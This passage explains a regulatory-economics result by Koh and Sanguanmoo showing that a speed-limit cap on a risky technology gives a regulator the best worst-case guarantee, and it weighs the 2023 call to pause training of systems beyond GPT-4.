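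Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. The company will stay below the cap only if it has a reason to, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more before an irreversible step. A company that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when society would also want it to, so the regulator is never worse off than if it had controlled the technology directly.

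Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would still want to follow at every later stage, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters for a pause that is supposed to end or tighten when new evidence arrives, because companies have less reason to take a promise seriously if they expect the government to regret it.

This argument applies maximin only to what the regulator doesn't know about the company. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and uses it to set the cap. That avoids the tie in the decision table but leaves open what the probability should be. The model also assumes the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly, and it includes only one company, so no rival abroad can take the lead. Even a company with favorable private evidence has to stay under the cap, which forgoes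 some benefits unless the company can share that evidence with the regulator.

Koh and Sanguanmoo say that waiting can also buy time to reduce the harm, and that their result still holds if the technology gradually becomes safer. They do not say how low the cap should be today. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider that call premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The lessons learned do count against the pause, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never materialises, and the safety of past systems is only limited evidence about the safety of much more capable ones.
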